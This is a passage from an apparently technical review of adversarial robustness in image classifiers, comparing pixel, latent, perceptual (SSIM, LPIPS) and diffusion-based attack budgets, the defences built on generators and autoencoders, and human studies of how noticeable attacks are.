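To test whether ordinary attacks leave the manifold, they ran PGD in an L∞ ball of radius 0.3 around letters from FONTS, then searched for the image closest to each attacked image that the program could draw. This was almost always the original letter, so the attacks pointed almost directly away from the manifold. On EMNIST, they replaced the manifold with a flat patch through 50 neighbouring training images and got the same result.

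The measurements show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but not that they point away from it more than random noise does. Random noise has only about √(50/784), or 25%, of its length inside a 50-dimensional patch, so it would also appear to leave almost at a right angle.

Training a classifier to have low loss everywhere on the manifold should also push attacks off it. Moving along the manifold then changes the loss very little, so the gradient points almost straight off it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a direct test on CIFAR-10, in which PGD had to stay either on or off a flat approximation of the manifold. The off-manifold attacks needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted PGD. The on-manifold attacks needed much larger changes, which were visually meaningful, such as turning a plane into a bird.

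### On-manifold robustness and test accuracy

Stutz and colleagues trained five classifiers at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error fell and latent attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of L∞ attacks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, because an on-manifold adversarial example is a plausible image that the classifier misclassifies, much like an ordinary test error.

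For L∞ attacks, the lack of a relation is partly a ceiling effect, because against one type of network these attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time regardless of test error. But L2 attacks, which succeeded less often, also showed no relation.

Training against latent attacks lowered test error on FONTS, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the VAE-GANs approximated the data less well. Random changes to the latent code did not help. Where the learned manifold was poor, Stutz and colleagues had the attacker search over shifts, shears, scalings and rotations of the real image instead. This restored the gain and worked better than applying the same transformations at random.

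Adversarial training in pixel space, by contrast, lowered accuracy. On FONTS, it required roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

The link between on-manifold robustness and test accuracy is much weaker when the training method varies than when the amount of data does. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on pixel attacks, latent attacks or both. The table gives their accuracy on clean images and under PGD attacks in pixel space and latent space.

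| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, pixel | MNIST, latent | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, pixel | CIFAR-10, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Pixel attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Latent attacks | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Both | 98.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

On-manifold robustness and generalisation are related but distinct. All four MNIST networks have almost the same test accuracy, yet their accuracy under latent attack ranges from 11% to 97%. Test accuracy is an average over typical images, whereas accuracy under attack depends on the worst image found near each one. A classifier can therefore have a low test error and still misclassify images in thin regions that pass close to most of the data.

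Latent training also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13 points. This conflicts with the gains on FONTS, but it fits the finding that the benefit depends on how well the generator approximates the data.

### One model for each class

If a latent attack turns a 5 into a 6, training on the result teaches the classifier to call a 6 a 5. The separate models that Stutz and colleagues trained for each class guard against this:

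$$S(x) = \{D_y(z) : \|z - E_y(x)\|_\infty \le \eta\}$$

The correct label y determines which model is used. The model for 5s was trained only on 5s, so it has no region of codes for 6s that the attack could reach.

To see how much this mattered, they repeated the experiment with one VAE-GAN for all classes. They cut η from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep the attacks close to the originals, but some still crossed into another class. Training on these attacks gave slightly lower test accuracy than ordinary training on both FONTS and EMNIST.

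Using a separate model for each class takes more computation, and each model learns from only its own share of the data and may need separate tuning. On EMNIST, the weight on reconstruction ranged from 2.25 for the digit 8 to 5.6 for the digit 1. Xiao and colleagues use less computation by having a single generator that receives the class as an extra input.

Neither method guarantees that the label stays correct. Some people's 5s look like 6s, and a decoder trained on 5s can exaggerate the resemblance. Using such a decoder also requires the correct label, which the developer has during training but not when a new image arrives.

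### The robust manifold defence

In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) first consider using a generator D to clean images. The system finds the code z* whose image D(z*) is closest to the input, rejects the input if the distance exceeds a limit r, and otherwise classifies D(z*). According to Lamb and colleagues, an early version fitted an untrained convolutional network to each image instead of using a trained generator.

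By 2019, Jalal and colleagues had an attack that reduced the accuracy of this cleaning method to zero. It looks for two codes whose images are close together but get different answers:

$$\max_{z,\,z'} \; \ell\big(f(D(z)),\, f(D(z'))\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|D(z) - D(z')\|_2 \le 2r + \varepsilon$$

Here ℓ compares two outputs of the classifier. The limit comes from the triangle inequality. If two inputs are ε apart and each is within r of its cleaned version, the cleaned versions are at most 2r + ε apart.

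A version of the attack that starts from a given digit reduced the accuracy of Defense-GAN, a published defence of this kind, to 3% on MNIST. Defense-GAN's designers had reported 96%, and an earlier attack with the same pixel budget had brought that down to 55%.

They then moved the search for pairs into training, penalising the classifier when its outputs for two similar images differ. This needs no labels, but the two images can belong to different classes. On CelebA, where the classifier distinguished men from women, paired images often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair. The attack changed the label in 57% of valid pairs before this training and 22% afterwards.

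Jalal and colleagues argue, again using the triangle inequality, that a classifier that resists such pairs also resists attacks on real images. But the inequality bounds the distances between images, not the differences between the classifier's answers. The answer on x can differ from the answer on D(z*), however close the two images are, because x contains details the decoder cannot produce. The argument works if the classifier receives only cleaned images.

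In practice, they combined the two kinds of attack. Starting from an MNIST network trained on pixel attacks, they took one small training step on 50 pairs, ran five more epochs (passes through the training data) of pixel training, and repeated the cycle about ten times. If they had used the pairs more often, the classifier could have learned the generator's artefacts and ended up guessing on real digits. The table gives accuracy under 40-step PGD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against consistency.

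| L2 limit | Pixel training | TRADES | Pixel training with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 95.2% |

All three networks were trained at a limit of 1.5. At a limit of 2.5, the first two lose 14 and 22 points, and the third loses only one. Either the third network is remarkably robust, or PGD, the only attack in these tests, fails because the network's gradients are misleading. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help tell which.

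It is also unclear how much the manifold contributed. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the step on the pairs moves the weights out of a poor solution, so that further pixel training finds a better one, but a random change to the weights might have the same effect.

### Images that lie exactly on a manifold

Latent training may fail to stop pixel attacks because the learned manifold is inexact. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) ruled out this explanation by changing the data. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, then replaced each of 76,680 photographs with the closest image the generator could make, measured by LPIPS plus the sum of pixel differences. The new dataset's manifold is known exactly because every image in it is an output of the generator.

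Their *dual manifold adversarial training* adds the losses from a pixel attack and a latent attack:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} \ell(f_\theta(D(z_i+\lambda)), y_i) \Big]$$

Here x_i = D(z_i), ε is 4/255 and η is 0.02. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 classifiers. The unseen attacks are fog, snow, elastic distortion, striped noise, JPEG compression, and L1- and L2-limited changes, each adjusted to fool the classifier. The column for unseen attacks gives the average of the seven published figures.

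| Training | Clean | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD | Unseen attacks | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 67.2% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 34.3% | 71.1% |
| Latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 18.0% | 73.9% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 40.9% | 74.7% |

Even with an exact manifold, latent training gave almost no protection against pixel attacks, but it raised clean accuracy by more than three points. A version that needed less compute, because it took only one attack step, raised clean accuracy by six points, to 80.8%.

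Combined training kept the gain in clean accuracy and nearly all the robustness to pixel attacks. When an image was counted as wrong if any of three pixel attacks fooled the classifier, accuracy was 38.8% with pixel training and 36.7% with combined training. Against unseen attacks, accuracy improved most over pixel training for fog (19.8% to 31.8%) and L2 changes (42.0% to 51.4%), but by only about one point for striped noise.

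The classifier with combined training saw two attacked versions of every image, so some of its advantage may come from the extra variety in its training data. A classifier trained on two different pixel attacks would be a fairer comparison. The latent figures are also less reliable because one generator covered all ten classes and nobody checked whether the attacked images kept their labels.

### Why neither training method covers the other

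The corner pixels of MNIST images show why latent training leaves gaps. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to this pixel keep their random starting values (unless the developer also shrinks all weights during training). An attacker can brighten the pixel and exploit those weights. Latent training does not change them either, because a good decoder also leaves the corner black.

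Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove a general result of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks. The more dimensions the input space has beyond those of the data, the more vulnerable an ordinarily trained network is to changes that move an input off the data manifold. The extra dimensions do not reduce the network's accuracy on new data, so test accuracy does not reveal the vulnerability.

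Training against pixel attacks has the reverse problem, because those attacks mostly leave the manifold. Xiao and colleagues analyse this with normally distributed data. Their loss is the negative log-likelihood, so moving a distance t from the centre in a direction with variance λ raises it by t²/(2λ). If the variance is 1 along the manifold and 0.01 across it, a step of 0.1 from the centre adds 0.005 to the loss along the manifold and 0.5 across it, so a pixel attacker moves across it.

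Training on these attacks then widens the model's estimate of the variance. For a simplified version of the min-max problem, in which L is the price of moving, the estimate grows by the factor

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{L\lambda}}$$

With L = 100, that is 2.6 across the manifold but only 1.02 along it. Pixel training therefore mainly trains the model to allow for noise. Latent attacks move farther in directions where the data vary more, and do not move across the manifold. The theory concerns how well a model fits the data, not its classification errors, but Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in the attacked images from their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

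*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) links L_p robustness to how much noise a network classifies as meaningful images. It defines a network's *perceptual manifold* for a concept as the set of images that the network assigns to that concept. For CLIP, which matches images with text, samples from the manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise to people. Networks with more adversarial robustness had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the failure of latent training, which never trains the network on such noise.

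### An autoencoder in front of the classifier

If latent training leaves off-manifold changes untouched, a developer might try to remove those changes before classification. MagNet did this with an autoencoder added after training. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, include the autoencoder in training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(D(E(x'))),\, y\big) \Big]$$

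The attacker changes pixels, and the classifier is trained on reconstructions of the attacked images. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.5% to 82.2%, 0.1 points below accuracy on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under the same attack rose from 19.2% to 33.7%.

These gains depend on the attacker not knowing about the autoencoder. Li and colleagues state that the autoencoder "must remain undetected by the adversary", and that attacking it and the classifier together would significantly weaken the defence. The main paper reports no test of this joint attack, although the training procedure already computes it.

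The paper's results show that 82.2% overstates white-box robustness. Li and colleagues also tested their network on images made by running PGD attacks against a separate network. Accuracy was 61.1% with the autoencoder and 61.3% without it. An attacker who knows the whole system can use those same images, so the system's true robust accuracy cannot exceed about 61%. With longer training, the autoencoder did help against transferred attacks, but by at most about five points rather than 34.

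A second warning sign is that a one-step attack reduced accuracy to 79.2%, while PGD, which takes many small steps, left it at 82.2%. PGD should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack if the attack targets the right model.

The autoencoder itself may do little to keep images on a manifold. For CIFAR-10 it has three convolutional layers with three filters each, and the published design has no step that compresses the image. Without that bottleneck, nothing obvious forces it to discard noise.

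Li and colleagues propose training many autoencoders, keeping the choice among them secret, and holding others in reserve. MagNet's designers had a similar plan, which Carlini and Wagner defeated by training their own autoencoders. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) lists Defense-GAN and autoencoder-based cleaning among the defences that were broken by attacks designed for them. These attacks run the cleaning step normally but use a simple approximation when computing its gradient. The approximation is unnecessary here because an attacker can compute gradients directly through a convolutional autoencoder.

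### Substituting one kind of robustness for the other

Training on latent attacks can be the better choice when the aim is accuracy on new images. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes a detector of AI-generated images that did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of image. Training it on attacks that altered an image generator's starting noise raised its average score from 79.19 to 94.63. Training on pixel attacks helped much less. The latent attacks were all images that a generator could produce, which is what the detector has to recognise.

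It does not follow that off-manifold attacks matter less. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) divides a classifier's expected loss under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{on}} + R_{\text{off}}, \qquad R_{\text{off}} \le \rho\, \ell_{\max}$$

The second part covers attacks whose internal features are far from those of the correct class. The proof treats ρ, the probability of such cases, as negligible because natural data rarely fall in that region. But an attacker chooses the input, so its rarity in natural data offers no protection. The size of ρ depends on where attacks end up, and ordinary pixel attacks on FONTS almost always left the manifold.

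A developer who needs both kinds of robustness has to train and test for both. Combined training had almost no downside on MNIST, but it gave only partial protection on harder images, where accuracy under latent attack was 28.5% for CIFAR-10 and 20.5% for StyleGAN images.

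## Perceptual distances and diffusion models as alternative budgets

An attack that caps reconstruction error also needs a constraint that keeps x' close to x, and most of the attacks described so far use a pixel norm for this. A perceptual distance, which is meant to follow human vision, can keep x' close to x without a pixel norm, but it does not measure whether x' is realistic. An image with faint static and one with slightly different lighting can be equally far from the original, although only the relit image could be a real photograph.

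Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, instead pull an image towards real data, but the result may drift away from x.

### Structural similarity

Structural similarity (SSIM) is the older of the two perceptual measures that researchers have used as budgets. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* by Hameed and György (2021) uses the form

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, x') = \frac{2\mu\mu' + C_1}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2c + C_2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2}$$

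where μ and μ' are the average pixel values of the two images, σ² and σ'² are their variances, and c is the covariance between them. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1.

For an image with an average pixel value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.98. Adding random static with a standard deviation of 0.1 has about the same L2 size but gives 0.89, because it makes the pattern match the original less closely.

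The set of images with SSIM above a given limit is awkward to work with, so Hameed and György instead put a separate lower limit on each of SSIM's two factors. Within a region that the attack also keeps the image inside, the images that satisfy either limit alone form a convex set. The attack penalises violations and adjusts the penalties as it runs.

On an MNIST network trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, PGD with the same limit fooled the network on 7% of digits. The SSIM attack fooled it on nearly all digits, and on more than 80% while keeping SSIM at 0.8 or higher. The SSIM attack had no pixel limit, so the two attacks drew on different sets of perturbations. In one example, two attacks changed the same image of a 3 by almost equal amounts in L1, L2 and L∞. The digit was nearly unrecognisable at an SSIM of 0.39 but still easy to read at 0.58.

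Hameed and György could still see changes in CIFAR-10 images with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.95 or more. SSIM also penalises a shifted or rotated copy much as an L_p norm does. Sen and colleagues had already found that SSIM is worse than L∞ at predicting what people notice.

### LPIPS

LPIPS compares what happens inside an image classifier when it processes each of the two images. Each layer of the classifier produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position that describes the patterns found there. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute the distance as follows:

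1. Rescale the list at each position to an L2 length of 1.
2. Divide the values in layer l by √(w_l h_l), where w_l and h_l are the width and height of its grid, so that layers with large grids do not dominate.
3. Join the values from all layers into one long vector φ(x), and take

$$d(x', x) = \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2$$

Suppose a position has the values (3, 4), which rescale to (0.6, 0.8). Doubling them to (6, 8) leaves the rescaled values unchanged, so the distance is zero. Swapping them to (4, 3) changes the rescaled values by 0.28. In a layer with a 2 × 2 grid and no other changes, this adds a distance of 0.14.

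The original LPIPS also weights the activations to fit human similarity judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out these weights because the distance works well without them.

Their *neural perceptual threat model* is the perturbation set

$$S(x) = \{x' : d(x', x) \le \varepsilon\}$$

A bound on the perceptual distance d is meant to approximate the set of changes that people cannot notice. This is similarity in the strict sense, so it excludes a visible sticker that leaves the label unchanged. The network that computes d can be the classifier under attack or a separate one. If it is the classifier under attack, each classifier has its own perturbation set, which changes during training.

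### Two attacks within an LPIPS limit

The first attack, Perceptual PGD, adapts both parts of ordinary PGD. Let J be the Jacobian of φ, which contains the rate at which each activation changes with each pixel. The best small step δ raises the loss as much as possible while moving the activations by at most α:

$$\max_\delta \; (\nabla \ell)^{\top} \delta \quad \text{such that} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \alpha$$

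The solution is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇ℓ. If two separate directions raise the loss equally fast but the first changes the activations five times as much, the attacker moves 25 times as far in the second. The attack therefore favours changes that barely affect the distance. If people notice those changes, the attack exploits an error in the distance.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so computing the inverse of JᵀJ directly is impractical. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the step with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying JᵀJ by vectors.

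If the step leaves the perturbation set, the attacker can search the straight line back to x for a point on the boundary, halving the interval ten times. That point is allowed but is usually not the nearest allowed image. The attacker can look for a closer one with a version of Newton's method, which usually takes two or three iterations. With ten halvings, each step of the attack needs 19 forward passes through the network when the classifier also computes the distance, compared with one for ordinary PGD.

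The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a penalty that is zero inside the limit:

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x', x) - \varepsilon\big)$$

Here ℓ is the margin by which the score of the highest-scoring wrong class exceeds that of the correct one. The penalty has the same form as the one Carlini and Wagner used against MagNet. The search starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result is outside the limit, up to a value of 100. A final projection brings any image that is still outside back within the limit.

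### How well LPIPS matches human judgement

Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an original and an altered photograph for two seconds and asked which was the original. If the change is invisible, people are right half the time. They collected about 1,000 answers for each attack at each of three strengths, then compared the share of correct answers with the average LPIPS distance. Using AlexNet to compute the distance, they found a correlation of 0.84 across 14 kinds of attack in the first version of the paper, and 0.94 across seven kinds in the final version.

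This is much better support than structural similarity has, but the correlation is between averages. It shows that attacks with larger LPIPS distances are generally easier to notice, but two images at the same distance may still differ in how noticeable they are. Most of the attacks in the study also were not designed with LPIPS in mind, so the correlation is weak evidence about images that an attacker has designed to exploit LPIPS's errors.

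### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on images generated by a faster version of LPA, which raises λ steadily within a single run and skips the final projection. Some training images therefore lie outside the perceptual distance limit, which does little harm in training, although it would be a fault in a test.

The main test used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and five attacks not used in PAT. These made L∞ changes, L2 changes, spatial distortions, colour changes and changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression uses. An image counted as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five attacks. Accuracy was 32.5% with PAT, 12.3% with training on L2 attacks and 0.5% with training on L∞ attacks.

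The first version of the paper breaks down its ImageNet-100 results by attack. In these results, an attack succeeded only if the classifier gave a specific wrong label chosen at random, which makes accuracy higher than if any wrong label counted.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Colour | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 0.1% |
| L∞ attacks | 78.5% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 5.2% | 40.4% | 0.3% |
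| L2 attacks | 75.0% | 60.5% | 54.4% | 16.7% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Spatial attacks | 77.1% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 73.7% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| PAT, distance from the classifier itself | 72.8% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 2.0% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 78.1% | 63.1% | 51.8% | 23.9% | 47.7% | 0.6% |

PAT came within a few points of the specialised classifiers on L∞ and L2 attacks, and did much better than either on spatial distortions. But LPA defeated every classifier, including those trained with PAT, and in the final version the most robust one kept only 2.4% accuracy. PAT therefore improves resistance to narrower attacks but does not make a classifier robust within the LPIPS limit. Because the participants chose the original image rather than naming its contents, the study also does not show how many LPA images kept their label.

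PAT's results depend heavily on the choice of distance network. On CIFAR-10, again in the first version, accuracy under the spatial attack was 7.7% when PAT computed the distance with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and 68.3% when it used a ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks.

### Attacks on LPIPS

LPIPS depends on a neural network, and small changes to an image can alter that network's activations much as they alter a classifier's answer. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) uses a reference image and two others, where people and the metrics rank the same one as closer to the reference. It found that imperceptible changes often reversed the metrics' ranking but not people's.

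The LPIPS distance can be small between images that look different, or large between images that look alike. *E-LPIPS* (2019) tests for both errors on ordinary photographs. In the first test, the attacker makes a photograph more like an unrelated one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original small. In the second, the attacker makes the LPIPS distance as large as possible within a small L2 ball, and the resulting images still looked very similar to the originals. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports the second error for L∞ changes of at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels.

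The first error is more serious for an attack budget because it can admit images whose correct label has changed, while the second only makes the test too narrow.

*E-LPIPS* reduces both errors by combining distances measured after many random transformations of the images. In the first test, on 30 photographs, the attacker could move an image about five times as far in L2 distance under LPIPS as under E-LPIPS. *R-LPIPS* instead uses adversarial training to make the distance more stable. Each method produces a different perturbation set that an attacker can also search for errors. Tramèr and colleagues' proof also applies to both, so a distance that never confused two classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

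### Noise as a budget

A diffusion model learns from images to which its developers have added known amounts of noise. With n for Gaussian noise, the noisy image at step k is

$$x_k = \sqrt{a_k}\, x + \sqrt{1 - a_k}\, n$$

where a_k falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k increases. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. To edit an existing image, a method called SDEdit adds only K steps' worth of noise and then removes it. Like the denoising autoencoder of Alain and Bengio, the model moves noisy images towards regions where data are dense, so the edited image should be more realistic than the input.

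The diagonal example shows why K acts as a budget. Suppose the data are spread evenly along the line and scatter around it with standard deviation 0.05. If we add noise of standard deviation σ to an altered input, without the rescaling by a_k, one ideal denoising step leaves on average a fraction 0.05²/(0.05² + σ²) of the input's displacement from the line. The denoiser cannot correct the noise along the line, because every position there is equally plausible.

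| Noise σ | Displacement off the line that remains | Typical random shift along the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0.2 |

With little noise, the attacker can keep unrealistic changes. More noise makes the result more realistic but can move it far enough from x to change its true label. In that example, the true label changes at a distance of 0.28 from x, so at σ = 0.2 about 8% of unattacked inputs would change label by chance. The noise level sets no firm limit on the distance from x, so an attack that must preserve the label needs another constraint.

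### Diff-PGD

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, supply that constraint with an L∞ ball. Their attack, Diff-PGD, runs PGD on pixels but computes the classifier's loss on the edited image:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\, \ell(f(\mathrm{SDEdit}_K(x')),\, y)\big)$$

The projection Π clips x' to within ε of x, as usual. The attack returns both x' and its edited version. The first obeys the pixel limit. The second is more realistic but may lie outside the ball, so a study that reports an L∞ limit for this attack has to state which image it tested. The set of edited versions is

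$$S(x) = \{\mathrm{SDEdit}_K(\hat{x}) : \|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

Projection is easy here because the attacker clips before denoising. Computing the gradient takes much more time and memory because it has to pass back through every denoising step. With three steps, one image took about 10 seconds and 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. Replacing the denoiser's Jacobian with a constant cut this to 5 seconds and 4 gigabytes. With this approximation, the attack still fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images at ε = 16/255 and 98.8% at 8/255.

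The attack also worked against a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean images before classification. The protected ResNet-50 was fooled by 35% of ordinary PGD images, 88% of the unedited Diff-PGD images and 72% of the edited ones. Unlike PGD, Diff-PGD had already optimised its changes to survive denoising.

Xue and colleagues asked 87 people to pick out the realistic pictures among clean, PGD and Diff-PGD versions of ten photographs. People chose the Diff-PGD versions more often than the PGD versions at the same limit of 16/255, though ten photographs are a small sample.

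### DiffAttack

DiffAttack, from *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), sets no limit on pixel changes. It uses Stable Diffusion, whose denoiser works on the latent codes of an autoencoder, whereas the Latent Transfer Attack of Shaar and colleagues uses only the autoencoder. The attacker runs the denoising process backwards from the original picture, rather than adding random noise, to get a noisy code that can be denoised into nearly the same picture. The attacker then changes that code over 30 rounds so that the denoised picture fools a surrogate classifier.

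The number of steps run backwards determines how much the picture can change. Chen and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features over two collections of images. Lower values mean the collections are more alike. Running ten of the 20 steps backwards gave an FID of 97.9, and running five gave 66.7, compared with 57.8 for the unaltered images.

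Going back fewer steps does not fully preserve the picture's layout, so the attack also penalises changes in the denoiser's self-attention, which represents how parts of the picture relate to one another. This penalty lowered the FID to 63.5, and a more accurate starting reconstruction lowered it to 62.3. Another loss term spreads out the attention that links the object's name to its place in the picture, which helps the attack transfer to other classifiers.

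With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of ten other classifiers to 39.2%, compared with 40.9% for the best pixel attack. Its FID was 62.6, compared with 79.8 for that pixel attack. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a pixel attack reduced accuracy more, to 58.4% compared with 65.4% for DiffAttack. DiffAttack also failed to fool Inception-v3 itself on 13.9% of images, while the pixel attacks almost always succeeded.

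FID compares the statistics of two collections of images, so it cannot show whether each image stayed close to its original. An attack could replace every photograph with a different realistic one and leave those statistics nearly unchanged.

### Human ratings of recent attacks

Newer attacks continue to drop the pixel limit. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation* (2025) describes AdvDiff, which steers denoising towards a target class as it generates an image. *IDATA* (2026), another diffusion attack, abandons L_p balls because, it says, pixel attacks fit the surrogate too closely and common preprocessing weakens them. It also says unrestricted attacks are harder to notice.

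The best evidence on how noticeable these attacks are comes from *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which tested three attacks that change colours (SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF) and three that use diffusion models (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) on a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ changes of 4/255. After screening, 346 people each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). The last column gives a Fréchet distance similar to FID but computed with a different network.

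| Attack | Success | Altered images | Real images | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1,329 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 548 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1,865 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of altered and real images differed by at most 0.2. AdvPP, which uses a generative model to keep its images close in meaning to the original, had the smallest difference, at 1.1. It also fooled the classifier least often. ACA had the next smallest difference, but its images were essentially new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, which is the failure to expect when a budget enforces realism without enough closeness to the original.

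The Fréchet distance ranked NCF as the most realistic attack and AdvPP as the least, the reverse of people's ratings. Sample size may explain part of this, because Fréchet distances tend to be larger for small collections, and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful images while NCF produced about 2,700. Even so, a low Fréchet distance is weak evidence that people will accept the images.

The robust classifier probably made the attacks more visible than they would be against an ordinary one. In Shaar and colleagues' smaller test, which used an ordinary ResNet-50, people took 57% of DiffAttack's images for originals. The *SCOOTER* study included no L_p attack, so it does not contradict the claim in *IDATA* that unrestricted attacks are harder to notice than pixel attacks. Its participants rated whether images looked modified but did not name the objects in them, so the success rates may include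 images whose true label changed.

### Five budgets compared

To fill gaps in the autoencoder methods, an experimenter could limit the LPIPS distance from the original input as well as the reconstruction error, or use a diffusion model instead of the autoencoder to judge realism. Either change would make the test depend on another trained network.

Robustness is also easier to prove under some budgets than others. If a cap on reconstruction error is combined with an L_p limit, any guarantee for the whole L_p ball also covers the smaller set of inputs that meet both limits. A proof for an LPIPS limit is harder because it has to account for the distance network as well as the classifier. For Diff-PGD's edited images, the denoiser and classifier can be treated as one network on an L∞ ball, so a proof is possible in principle but has to cover every denoising step.

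| Budget | Closeness to x | Realism | Cost of projection | Reproducibility | Openness to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_p ball | Exact in pixels, but a poor match to perception | No check | Very low: clip or shrink the change | High: needs only p and ε | High: established methods |
| Reconstruction error | None without a second limit | Direct check, with known errors both ways | High: gradient steps that may miss the nearest allowed image | Needs the autoencoder and τ | Inherits L_p proofs if the second limit is an L_p ball |
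| Latent ball | Varies with the decoder; the label may change | As good as the decoder's output | Very low: clip or shrink the code | Needs the autoencoder and η | Moderate: randomised smoothing of codes |
| LPIPS | Good match to perception on average, but open to attack | No direct check | High: repeated passes through a network | Needs the distance network, its layers and ε | Low: a proof must cover two networks |
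| Diffusion | Weakens as noise increases; needs a second limit | Strong pull towards real data, but people still notice changes | Low if the attacker clips before denoising, though gradients are expensive | Needs the model, sampler, noise level and random draws | Low: a proof must cover every denoising step |

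## Tabular data and language-model activations

A person can look at an attacked photograph and say what it shows, but few people could interpret a row of a large database this way, and nobody could interpret a language model's activations. Experimenters working with tabular data or activations therefore have little human judgement to check a perturbation budget against.

### An impossible customer

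Suppose a bank records each customer's age, years as a customer, and account type (student, standard or business). The standard deviation is 15 years for age and 10 years for time as a customer, so the experimenter divides each of these two columns by its standard deviation to put them on the same scale. The account type becomes three numbers, with a 1 for the customer's type and a 0 for the other two.

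| Record | Age | Years as a customer | Account | L2 distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 18 | student | 0 |
| First alteration | 17 | 20 | student | 0.28 |
| Second alteration | 20 | 18 | standard | 1.41 |

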